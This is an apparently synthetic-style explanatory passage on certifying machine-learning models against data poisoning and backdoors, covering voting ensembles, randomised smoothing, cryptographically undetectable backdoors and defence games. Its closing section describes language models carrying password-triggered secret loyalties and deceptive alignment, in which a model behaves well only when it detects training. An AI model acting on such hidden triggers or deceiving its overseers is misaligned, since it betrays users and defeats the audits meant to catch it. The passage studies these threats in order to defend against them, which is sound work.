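Voting can also certify generated text. Suppose k language models, each trained on one part of the data, vote on each word in turn. If the first word is certified against r changes to the data, it stays the same under any such attack, so the models vote on the second word after the same beginning, and the argument repeats for each later word. The whole text is therefore certified against the smallest number of changes certified for any of its words. If 199 words of a 200-word answer are certified against nine changes and one is certified against two, the answer is certified against two. Long answers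 will usually have weak certificates, and each word requires k model evaluations.

### Smoothing over random training sets

In randomised smoothing, the defender repeatedly adds random variation to the training data and trains a model, then predicts the label that the models return most often. A few altered examples can only slightly change the distribution of the randomised training sets, and therefore the probability of each prediction.

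Random subsampling gives a simple version of the certificate. Suppose that each model trains on K examples drawn at random from n, and that the adversary replaces b of them. A subsample contains an altered example with probability at most Kb/n, so the probability of any prediction changes by at most that amount. The most likely label stays the same as long as its lead in probability over every other label exceeds

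2Kb/n.

With n = 50,000, K = 500 and two labels with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the prediction withstands 19 replacements. If 100 fixed parts of the same size vote 70 to 30, the prediction is certified against only nine, because each replacement may affect two parts.

But the defender has to estimate the 70% by training models. If 700 of 1,000 models choose the label, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of only 66.1% on the probability, with 95% confidence, and the certificate falls to 16 replacements. The certificate also has a 5% chance of being wrong for each test input, which the defender can reduce by training more models or accepting a smaller certificate.

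A fixed set of random subsamples without this statistical estimate is a poor defence. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, compared such subsamples with hashed parts, using 50 models on CIFAR-10. An example belongs to one random subsample on average, but a few examples belong to many, and the adversary can alter those. With five changes allowed, none of the 10,000 predictions were certified using random subsamples, compared with 7,268 using hashed parts.

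Other forms of smoothing add noise to labels or inputs. Levine and Feizi describe a method by Rosenfeld and co-authors as equivalent to flipping each training label with a fixed probability and taking the consensus. For linear classifiers, the result can be calculated exactly without training many noisy models. Its predictions for half the CIFAR-10 images withstood 175 changed labels, compared with 392 for voting. Weber and co-authors instead add noise to the training inputs and certify against small edits to them. On a training set of 13,007 images of ones and sevens, their largest certificate covered a total change equivalent to two pixels across the whole set.

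### How much poison any defence can tolerate

All these certificates are small when each model needs many examples. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that this is unavoidable. Take a test input x, and let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict its label reliably. The conjecture is that, with a training set of size N, an adversary who alters about

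N/n

examples, up to a constant factor, can reduce any learner to guessing on x. If a task needs 1,000 clean examples, a training set of 100,000 can tolerate only on the order of 100 altered ones. The conjecture excludes learners that ignore the data, since a learner that always predicts 0 needs no examples and no attack can change it.

Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three types of task. In the easiest to follow, there are m equally common inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner can only memorise. It needs about m examples to have a good chance of seeing x. In a training set of size N, x occurs about N/m times, and an adversary can remove all information about x's label by altering those examples. In the second, each label corresponds to one cluster of inputs, and the learner has to work out which. In the third, the inputs with each label follow a Gaussian distribution with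 an unknown centre.

They also give a more general argument. Suppose two possible data distributions call for different labels at x and have total variation distance v. Telling them apart takes at least on the order of 1/v clean examples. An adversary who alters about vN examples can make data from one distribution look like data from the other. This does not prove the conjecture, because a task may need many more examples than any single pair of distributions implies. No general proof or counterexample seems to have appeared since.

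If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. With parts of size n there are N/n models, most of them correct, and an adversary has to corrupt a fixed share of them. A defender could then improve robustness only by finding learners that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the models on randomly transformed copies of the images. The models reached the same accuracy with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on GTSRB. Using more parts then roughly doubled the certified attack size on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on GTSRB, at similar accuracy.

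The conjecture concerns an adversary who targets a single test input. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that applying it to each test input separately may overestimate the effect of an indiscriminate attack, because the poison needed for one input may be useless or counterproductive for another.

### From single predictions to a target distribution

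A target sample converts certificates for single predictions into a bound on the target error. Suppose first that the training set S in hand is clean and that the defender wants to know what future attacks could do. Call a labelled target example safe if the prediction is correct and its certificate covers the whole budget. Whichever allowed attack takes place, the learner can be wrong only on examples that are not safe. With m labelled examples drawn from T independently of S, and with probability at least 1−δ,

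err_T(L(S′)) ≤ 1 − certified accuracy + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), for every S′ in B(S).

This inequality follows directly from the pointwise certificates. It applies to any T and needs no density ratio. It holds even if a future adversary reads the target sample, because the set of safe examples depends only on S. For CIFAR-10 with 50 parts and 10,000 test images, the error after any nine insertions or deletions is at most about 51%, compared with 30% without an attack. If T is one of the ten classes, with 1,000 test images, the certified accuracy must be measured on that class, and the margin grows from 1.2 to 3.9 percentage points.

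Even if the training set S′ is already poisoned, the defender can use unlabelled target inputs to bound the harm from poisoning. The clean sample differs from S′ in at most ηn replacements, so clean training would have produced the same prediction on any input whose prediction is certified against that many. The harm is therefore at most the share of T without such a certificate. The defender can estimate this share from a sealed sample of these inputs, without assuming that any classifier is perfect. Covering other attacks on the same clean sample requires certificates against 2ηn replacements.

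In the cut-off example with 1,000 clean examples and η = 1%, the adversary may replace ten examples and affect up to 20 models. With 50 parts of about 20 examples each, a prediction needs about 45 of the 50 votes to be safe. The models disagree on inputs near the true cut-off, so only about a fifth of T is safe. With 200 parts of about five examples each, each model is less accurate, but a prediction needs only about 120 of the 200 votes, and a little over half of T is safe. The bound on the target error is then about 44%.

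No single attack could cause that much error; the actual limit is about 22%. A corrupted model still has only one cut-off, so it cannot vote wrongly on both sides of 0.55. If the adversary raises all 20 cut-offs, inputs above 0.55 become vulnerable, but those below it become safer.

### One corruption for all test points

The averaged certificate bounds the harm from an adversary who sees each test point before altering the training data. By the order-of-moves inequality, the bound also holds for an adversary who must choose a single corrupted training set for all test points, but it can be much larger than the harm that adversary can cause. The following example has three models and three test points.

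| Test point | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| x₂ | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| x₃ | Wrong | Correct | Correct |

Each of the three points has a correct majority of two to one, which an adversary can overturn by corrupting one model, so the pointwise bound on the error is 100%. But corrupting model 1 cannot change the result for x₃, and whichever model the adversary corrupts, one of the three predictions stays correct. The true limit is therefore 67%.

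Chen and colleagues compute this joint limit, which they call a collective certificate. Each model gets a variable that is 1 if the adversary corrupts the model and 0 if not, and a solver looks for the choice within the budget that overturns the most predictions. Solving this integer program exactly is NP-hard, so the time needed may grow exponentially with the problem's size. They therefore divide the test points into small groups, solve each group separately and add up the results. The sum is still a valid limit, because no single attack can overturn more predictions in a group than the best attack on that group. With one test point per group, the sum reduces to the pointwise certificate.

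The next table gives their results for CIFAR-10 with 50 models and 10,000 test images.

| Models the adversary can corrupt | Certified accuracy, point by point | Certified accuracy, jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 58.6% | 61.5% |
| 10 | 47.1% | 51.1% |

The solver had two seconds per test point, or about 5.6 hours for 10,000 points. Within that limit, solving small groups gave better certificates than attempting the whole problem at once. On two smaller tasks with only two labels, the solver found the exact joint limit within 100 seconds. One of these tasks was predicting electricity prices with 20 models. With one model corrupt, the joint certificate lowered the limit on how many predictions an adversary could change from 142 to 85.

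The joint figures describe a fixed set of test points. Extending them to T requires a larger margin, because the worst set of models for T may differ from the worst set for the sample. If the adversary can corrupt 10 of 50 models, there are about 10 billion possible sets. Corrupting a given set could cause errors on a fixed share of T, which the sample estimates, so the usual correction for many candidates applies. With 10,000 target examples, the margin is 3.6 percentage points instead of 1.2. The joint bound on the target error is then 52.5%, compared with 54.2% for the pointwise bound, so less than half of the four-point advantage remains. With the same certified accuracies but fewer than about 3,400 target examples, the pointwise certificate gives the better bound.

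### Bounding the training process itself

Voting changes how the defender trains, but the method in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) certifies an existing model and training algorithm without modifying them. Its guarantee holds even if an adversary alters a bounded number of examples and labels in any way.

The defender can track every value that each parameter could have reached during training. Suppose that a model has one parameter and trains on batches of 100 examples with a step size of 0.1. Each example's gradient pushes the parameter up or down, and the training algorithm limits each gradient to between −1 and 1. If the adversary controls one example in the batch, the average gradient can change by at most 0.02 and the parameter by at most 0.002. After the first step, the defender knows the parameter only to within a range. The gradients of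 the clean examples depend on the parameter, so they also have ranges, and the parameter's range widens with each step. After training, a prediction is certified if every parameter value in the final range gives the same label.

In the simple version described here, the defender trains one model instead of dozens and tracks a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. The certificates are sound, but the method may fail to certify some safe predictions because the ranges between these limits include combinations of parameter values that no attack could produce. These combinations may accumulate over a long training run.

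*Abstract Gradient Training* extends this kind of certificate to adversaries who add or remove examples, as well as those who edit them within set limits. The same calculation applies to machine unlearning, where a developer must show how removing someone's data affects a model, and to differential privacy, which concerns how much one person's record can affect the result.

A defender can also search the final range of parameters for the values that cause the highest average error on a sample from the target distribution. This search may be difficult, but it respects the fact that one attack produces only one set of parameter values. Checking each target input separately is easier, but again allows the adversary a different attack for every input.

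Mixed-integer programming can avoid the loose ranges. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* represents training and the adversary's choices as one optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving it exactly gives the worst attack itself instead of an upper limit on its effect. The problem grows with the number of training steps and parameters, and solving time can grow exponentially, so the approach is likely to be practical only for small models and short training runs.

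### Stable predictions can be wrong

A classifier that labels every input 1 is perfectly stable, because no change to the training data affects it. In the cut-off example, it is wrong on half of T. A stability certificate computed on unlabelled target inputs would correctly show that poisoning cannot change this classifier's predictions, but would not reveal its 50% error.

Useful models have the same problem to a smaller degree. If all 50 models in a vote make the same mistake, the wrong label wins 50 to 0 and withstands at least 24 changes. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with hashed parts and a budget of five, 7,268 predictions had a pointwise certificate, but 1,404 of them were wrong. To tell correct certified predictions from wrong ones, a defender needs labelled examples from T or, as with certificates of correctness, an assumption about the true labelling rule.

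## How this differs from robustness to altered test inputs

A stability certificate against poisoning guarantees that a prediction would stay the same despite changes to the training data. Most research on adversarial robustness concerns changes to the test input instead. There, the model has already been trained on clean data, and the adversary slightly alters an input before the model classifies it, for example by adjusting the pixels of an image.

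### Two risks side by side

For each input x, let U(x) be the set of inputs that the adversary could substitute for it, such as all images within a set distance of x. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, defines the robust risk of a classifier h as

R(h) = average over (x, y) of the max over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y].

The risk from poisoning is, as before,

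W(S) = max over S′ in B(S) of the average over (x, y) of 1[L(S′)(x) ≠ y].

Here both averages are over the target distribution T.

| | Altered test inputs | Poisoning against a target distribution |
|---|---|---|
| What the adversary controls | The input at prediction time | Part of the training data |
| When the adversary acts | After training, separately for each input | Before training, once for all inputs |
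| How the budget is measured | Size of the change to each input | Number or share of altered examples |
| What a certificate covers | One finished model, on all inputs close to a given one | Average error on T, for one finished model or for every model that an allowed attack could produce |

Robust risk and the vulnerable share V(S) both take the maximum inside the average, so the adversary can respond to each test example separately. For V(S), this means the adversary sees the test example before poisoning the data. More data helps much more against altered inputs than against poisoning. In the realizable setting, poisoning at a fixed contamination rate η leaves a vulnerable share of order dη however large the sample is. Against altered inputs, Montasser's learner achieves a robust risk of order d/n, which tends to zero as n grows, provided the training data are clean and some classifier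 in the class has zero robust risk.

That learner takes a majority vote because, for some classes, even with d = 1, no learner that returns a single classifier from the class can guarantee a low robust risk. The classifier may be right on nearly every input from T and still be wrong on some altered version of most of them. Montasser proves that the harmful alterations vary with the training sample. If many classifiers are trained on different random samples, only a small share of them usually misclassify any one altered input, so the majority is still right.

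### Neither guarantee implies the other

The constant classifier that labels every input 1 is as stable against altered inputs as it is against poisoning, but in the cut-off example it is wrong on half of T.

Robust risk is stricter than stability because it also counts inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any alteration. But a low robust risk for the current model does not mean that the next model will be safe from poisoning. Suppose T is a group that makes up 1% of D, whose members share the same correct label and have inputs that are close together and far from everyone else's. A learner that takes a majority vote among nearby training examples classifies the whole group correctly when trained on clean data, and no small change to an input alters its prediction, so the robust risk is zero. An adversary with η = 0.6% can flip more than half of the group's training labels and raise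 the target error to 100%.

Conversely, a learner can be immune to poisoning but vulnerable to altered test inputs. For example, a learner that returns the cut-off 0.55 regardless of its training data cannot be affected by poisoning, and its target error is zero. But every input from T lies within 0.05 of the cut-off, so an adversary who can alter a test reading by slightly more than 0.05 can reverse every prediction, which makes the robust risk 100%.

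Robust risk may also fail to reveal poisoning. If the adversary can change inputs by up to 0.01, a classifier with the correct cut-off is vulnerable on inputs between 0.54 and 0.56, which make up 20% of T. If poisoned training data moves the cut-off to 0.56, the target error rises from zero to 10%, but the robust risk stays at 20%, because the vulnerable inputs are now those between 0.55 and 0.57.

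### Average error and the worst input

A sealed target sample certifies only the classifier's average error over T, so the defender does not know which inputs the classifier gets wrong. It also gives no information about inputs that T never produces, which may include altered versions of the sampled inputs.

A defender can certify robust risk in the same way by checking, for each target example, whether any input in U(x) gets the wrong label. Each check has a yes-or-no result, so the usual Hoeffding margin applies. But U(x) is usually far too large to search, and failing to find a harmful alteration does not prove that none exists. The result would also be an average over T, so it would not rule out failure on a particular input.

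A guarantee about average error is weak where one mistake can do great harm. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives medicine, law and automated AI research as examples. It notes that some proposed training methods come with proofs of good behaviour in all but a fraction ε of cases. With ε = 0.1%, a system that makes a million decisions could fail in 1,000 of them, and an adversary may be able to bring about those cases. The agenda lists limiting the harm from such failures as an open problem.

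### Backdoors and the missing sample

In a backdoor attack, which the threat model has excluded so far, the adversary can combine both threats by poisoning the training data and later adding a trigger, such as a small mark on an image, to a test input. For any one trigger, the altered inputs have a fixed distribution, obtained by drawing an example from D, adding the trigger to its input and keeping its correct label. A backdoor is then an attack on this triggered distribution, from which the defender has no sample.

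With 1,000 labelled triggered examples, the defender could use the usual hold-out test to certify the model's error on triggered inputs. Testing on samples from D is not a substitute, because they may never include triggered inputs. PQ learning, which allows abstention on unfamiliar inputs, would also require a sample of triggered inputs, though these could be unlabelled.

A backdoor is possible when a class of classifiers can fit the ordinary data and still label unfamiliar inputs however the adversary wants. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) introduces a measure of this ability, called memorization capacity, and proves that it determines how vulnerable a learning problem is to backdoors.

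The cut-off example shows how much the class of classifiers matters. Ordinary inputs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the trigger adds 2 to an input, and the adversary wants triggered inputs with the correct label 1 to receive the label 0. No cut-off can do this without also giving 0 to every ordinary input. If the learner instead chooses an interval of inputs to label 1, the interval from 0.55 to 1.5 is right on all of D and labels everything between 2 and 3 as 0. When the learner makes its interval as long as the data allow, one poisoned example with input 2 and label 0 is enough for the attack. The resulting classifier fits every training example, so the attack can't be detected from its training error.

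A defender who knows the possible triggers can look for signs of a trigger during training. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) describes experiments with adversarial training, which trains a classifier to give each training input and its altered versions the same label. The training loss on altered inputs rose with the share of poisoned data, and classifiers with a low loss also did well on altered test inputs. The paper also proves that removing enough of the poisoned examples and learning a classifier that resists the triggers are nearly equivalent problems in terms of the data they require.

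### A certificate for small triggers

If the trigger can change an input only slightly, the defender can certify each ordinary input together with all inputs close to it, and does not need a sample of triggered inputs. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) does this for an adversary who alters both training and test data. The certificate assumes limits on the number of altered training examples, the change to each one's input, the change to its label, and the change to the test input. The adversary may not insert or delete examples.

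The defence is a form of randomised smoothing. To train each model in an ensemble, the defender draws k of the n training examples at random with replacement, adds random noise to their inputs and, optionally, flips some labels. The defender also adds noise to the test input before each model votes.

The certificate depends on how far an attack can shift the distribution of the randomised data. An f-divergence measures the difference between a distribution P and a reference distribution Q:

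D_f(P‖Q) = average under Q of f(p/q),

where p/q is the ratio of their densities and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives total variation distance. Rose and Oprea derive a limit τ on the divergence that any allowed attack can cause. They then calculate the smallest lead that the winning label could have after a shift of that size. If the lead cannot become negative, the prediction is certified.

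Suppose the adversary can move each altered training input by a distance of at most u and the test input by at most v, and that the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For total variation distance, the limit is

τ = Σ Pr[s of the k drawn examples are altered] · δ(√(s·u² + v²)/σ), summed over s from 0 to k.

Here δ(r) = 2Φ(r/2) − 1 is the total variation distance between two Gaussians whose centres are r standard deviations apart, and Φ(a) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below a. If the adversary has altered m examples, s follows a binomial distribution with k draws and probability m/n.

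With k = 100, m/n = 1%, u = v = 0.5 and σ = 1, τ is about 0.27, so the attack can change the probability of any label by at most 27 percentage points. A prediction is certified if its lead exceeds about 54 points, as with a vote of 77% to 23%. Without a trigger, v is zero and a lead of about 30 points is enough. Subsampling without noise would not certify even a unanimous vote here, because 63% of the subsamples contain an altered example and any of those could produce the wrong label. Total variation distance keeps the arithmetic simple, but other choices of f can give stronger certificates.

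Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each handwritten-digit task and 1,000 for each colour-photograph task. They set both u and v to 1 for the task of telling ones from sevens, which is equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white if pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. With 2% of the training images poisoned, their method had a certified accuracy above 45%. The method of Weber and co-authors, which adds noise to the whole training set without subsampling, certified essentially nothing once more than 0.5% was poisoned. That method keeps every poisoned example, so its noise must grow with the total amount of poison, whereas a subsample usually contains only a few poisoned examples.

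A certified accuracy of 45% implies that the error on triggered inputs is at most 55%, plus a sampling margin. With two labels, guessing would do as well, so the result offers little protection, although it lets a defender analyse a wider range of attacks. The benefit of limiting the change to each training image also disappeared quickly. On the full set of ten digits, without a trigger, limiting the distance to 2 gave almost the same certificates as no limit. Random label flips helped only on tasks with two labels.

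A partition-and-vote certificate covers triggers of any size if the defender computes it when the input arrives, because each poisoned example still affects only one model. It guarantees that poisoning did not change the prediction for that input. But the trigger may also cause errors in cleanly trained models, as altered test inputs often do.

### Backdoors planted by the trainer

These certificates assume that the defender trains the models, so a company that buys a model from an outside supplier has less protection. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that hires a firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on held-out applications, but this check misses unusual behaviour on rare inputs. The firm could keep a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application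 so that the model approves it.

They prove two main results about such backdoors, each under a cryptographic assumption. One applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model checks whether part of its input is a valid signature and, if so, overrides the normal prediction. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), no efficient program without the key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored models differ. The two models therefore have practically the same error under D, but someone who reads the model's code might notice the signature check.

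The other result applies to networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights, and it holds even when the defender can inspect every weight and all the training data. The trainer uses the correct algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one type of these networks, telling the backdoored model from an honestly trained one would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. For another, the proof relies on the assumed hardness of finding a hidden cluster in a random network.

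This limits what any test of a finished model can certify. Suppose the honest algorithm always produced models that no small change to an input could fool. An efficient test that certified every robust model and no other would accept the honest model and reject the backdoored one, but the proof rules out any efficient test that tells them apart. The defender can still make predictions more stable, without detecting a backdoor, by adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's outputs. This protects against triggers much smaller than the noise, but more noise makes the predictions less accurate.

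The 2022 proofs do not show how powerful the hidden key is. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the lattice-based construction, someone without the key can efficiently find more harmful alterations than the key provides. Their own backdoor works in deep networks and gives the trainer a provable advantage, but it produces the opposite kind of error, in which two very different inputs lead to almost the same output.

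Bogdanov and colleagues' result requires integer inputs within a fixed range and a first layer that compresses the input with fixed random weights. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that only the first layer can bring the outputs of different inputs close together. Pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs exist even in honest models, but finding them is computationally infeasible. A trainer who plants a backdoor chooses the random weights so that they know such a pair in advance. Honest and backdoored models have nearly the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help a defender tell them apart.

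Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an adversary who can only poison data cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. If the rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples, the learner has to learn that rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs could run the same training and recover the rule. The adversary therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

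Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. With a simple key, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together as the number of examples grew. With a key that made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance level.

The result assumes that the defender has labelled examples drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's, including triggered ones. Kaneko notes that access to the model's weights alone does not provide these examples, which in practice come from deliberate testing or from analysing past incidents. The theorem therefore removes the cryptographic obstacle for poisoned models, but the defender must still obtain such a sample.

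### When the trigger is random

A defender may be able to recognise a trigger when it appears, even if searching for it in advance is hopeless. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses this possibility as a game in which the attacker can modify a classifier directly.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D and an original classifier f from a given class.
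2. Chance selects the trigger, an input x* drawn from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f* from the same class. It must give x* a different label from f but disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of D.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input from D, or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and must decide which.

The defender sees the classifier's full description and can use it to label random inputs from D. In the cut-off example, with D uniform between 0 and 1 and ε = 1%, the attacker can move the cut-off by at most 0.01. A valid backdoor exists only if x* lies within 0.01 of 0.55, which has about a 2% chance. The defender wins when the attacker has no valid backdoor, so a defender who always answers "clean" wins about 99% of the time.

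For a general class, Christiano and colleagues adapt the voting learner of Hanneke and colleagues. The defender uses the classifier it was given to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, trains on them, and predicts the label of the suspicious input. The probability that a sample this small contains an input on which f and f* disagree is at most 1/5, so the learner usually recovers the original label. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and flags the input if the result differs from the classifier's label.

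The defender's best possible probability of winning is 1 minus a term of order dε, or one half if that is larger. With d = 20 and ε = 0.001%, the defender wins with probability at least 99.7%, using the constants in the proof. If ε is of order 1/d, the defence can fail completely. For example, suppose the class can label 20 equally common inputs in every possible way, and ε = 5%. If the attacker picks the original labelling at random and changes only the label of x*, the result is another random labelling, so the defender can only guess.

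Defence also fails if the attacker sees x* before choosing f. Suppose each classifier in the class assigns the label 1 to exactly one input. The attacker can choose an f that assigns 1 to x* and an f* that assigns 1 to another random input. Whether the defender receives f or f*, it sees a classifier that assigns 1 to one random input and 0 to another, so it cannot tell which it received. This happens even though the class has VC dimension 1.

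The general strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class. They also prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, none exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because obfuscation can make the code of f and f* indistinguishable to any efficient program.

For some classes, defence is easier than learning. A decision tree labels an input by following a series of yes-or-no questions, and Christiano and colleagues' defence for uniformly random inputs counts those questions. In a tree with 1,000 final labels, at most about one random input in 1,000 needs 20 questions or more. If two trees disagree on x* but on no more than one input in 2⁴⁰, their paths for x* must contain at least 40 questions in total. When the original tree's path has fewer than 20, as it almost always does, the backdoored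 tree's path has more than 20, and the defender can reject it.

In this game the trigger comes from D, a distribution the defender can sample. Any particular trigger may be extremely rare, but the attack must work for a typical draw, so a trigger that the adversary designs, such as a digital signature, does not qualify.

### Language models and behaviour outside the sample

A language model may have a hidden behaviour that appears only on prompts the developer never tests. If the behaviour occurs on one prompt in a million, a random test of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of detecting it requires about 3 million prompts. Over 100 million uses, it would occur about 100 times. If the behaviour requires a secret phrase that is absent from the test distribution, testing on prompts from that distribution will never reveal it. The certificate for the tested distribution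 can still be correct in all these cases.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, considers how data poisoning could affect much more capable AI systems. Someone could poison the training data to give a model a secret loyalty to one person or group. The model might act on that loyalty only when given a password, or it might pursue the hidden goal all the time. The note argues that such attacks could become catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research, because a disloyal model could tamper with the training of its successors.

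If the loyalty has no password, ordinary tests are more likely to reveal it, and Forethought judges that current audits probably could. But a more capable model might hide it better, and the most harmful behaviour might occur only in rare, high-stakes situations. Forethought therefore calls for experiments in which neither the attacker nor the defender fully knows the inputs the model will face after release. This setting is more realistic than one with a sample from T, but the hold-out certificate is no longer available.

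Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly when those signs are absent. They note that the analogy is flawed because their defence requires an attack that works for a random trigger, but a deceptive model's trigger would arise from ordinary training, and nothing would make it random. Retraining on the model's own outputs might also reproduce the problem. They think methods that examine how a model computes its answer, like the one for decision trees, are more promising, but they have few examples.

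Under Forethought's preferred protection, companies would keep a tamper-proof record of everything used in training, use it to filter out poisoned data and guide later audits, and prevent anyone from replacing the audited model. Christiano and colleagues likewise suggest that access to the whole training process might reveal a trigger hidden in the finished model. The record would have to be nearly complete, because Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor.
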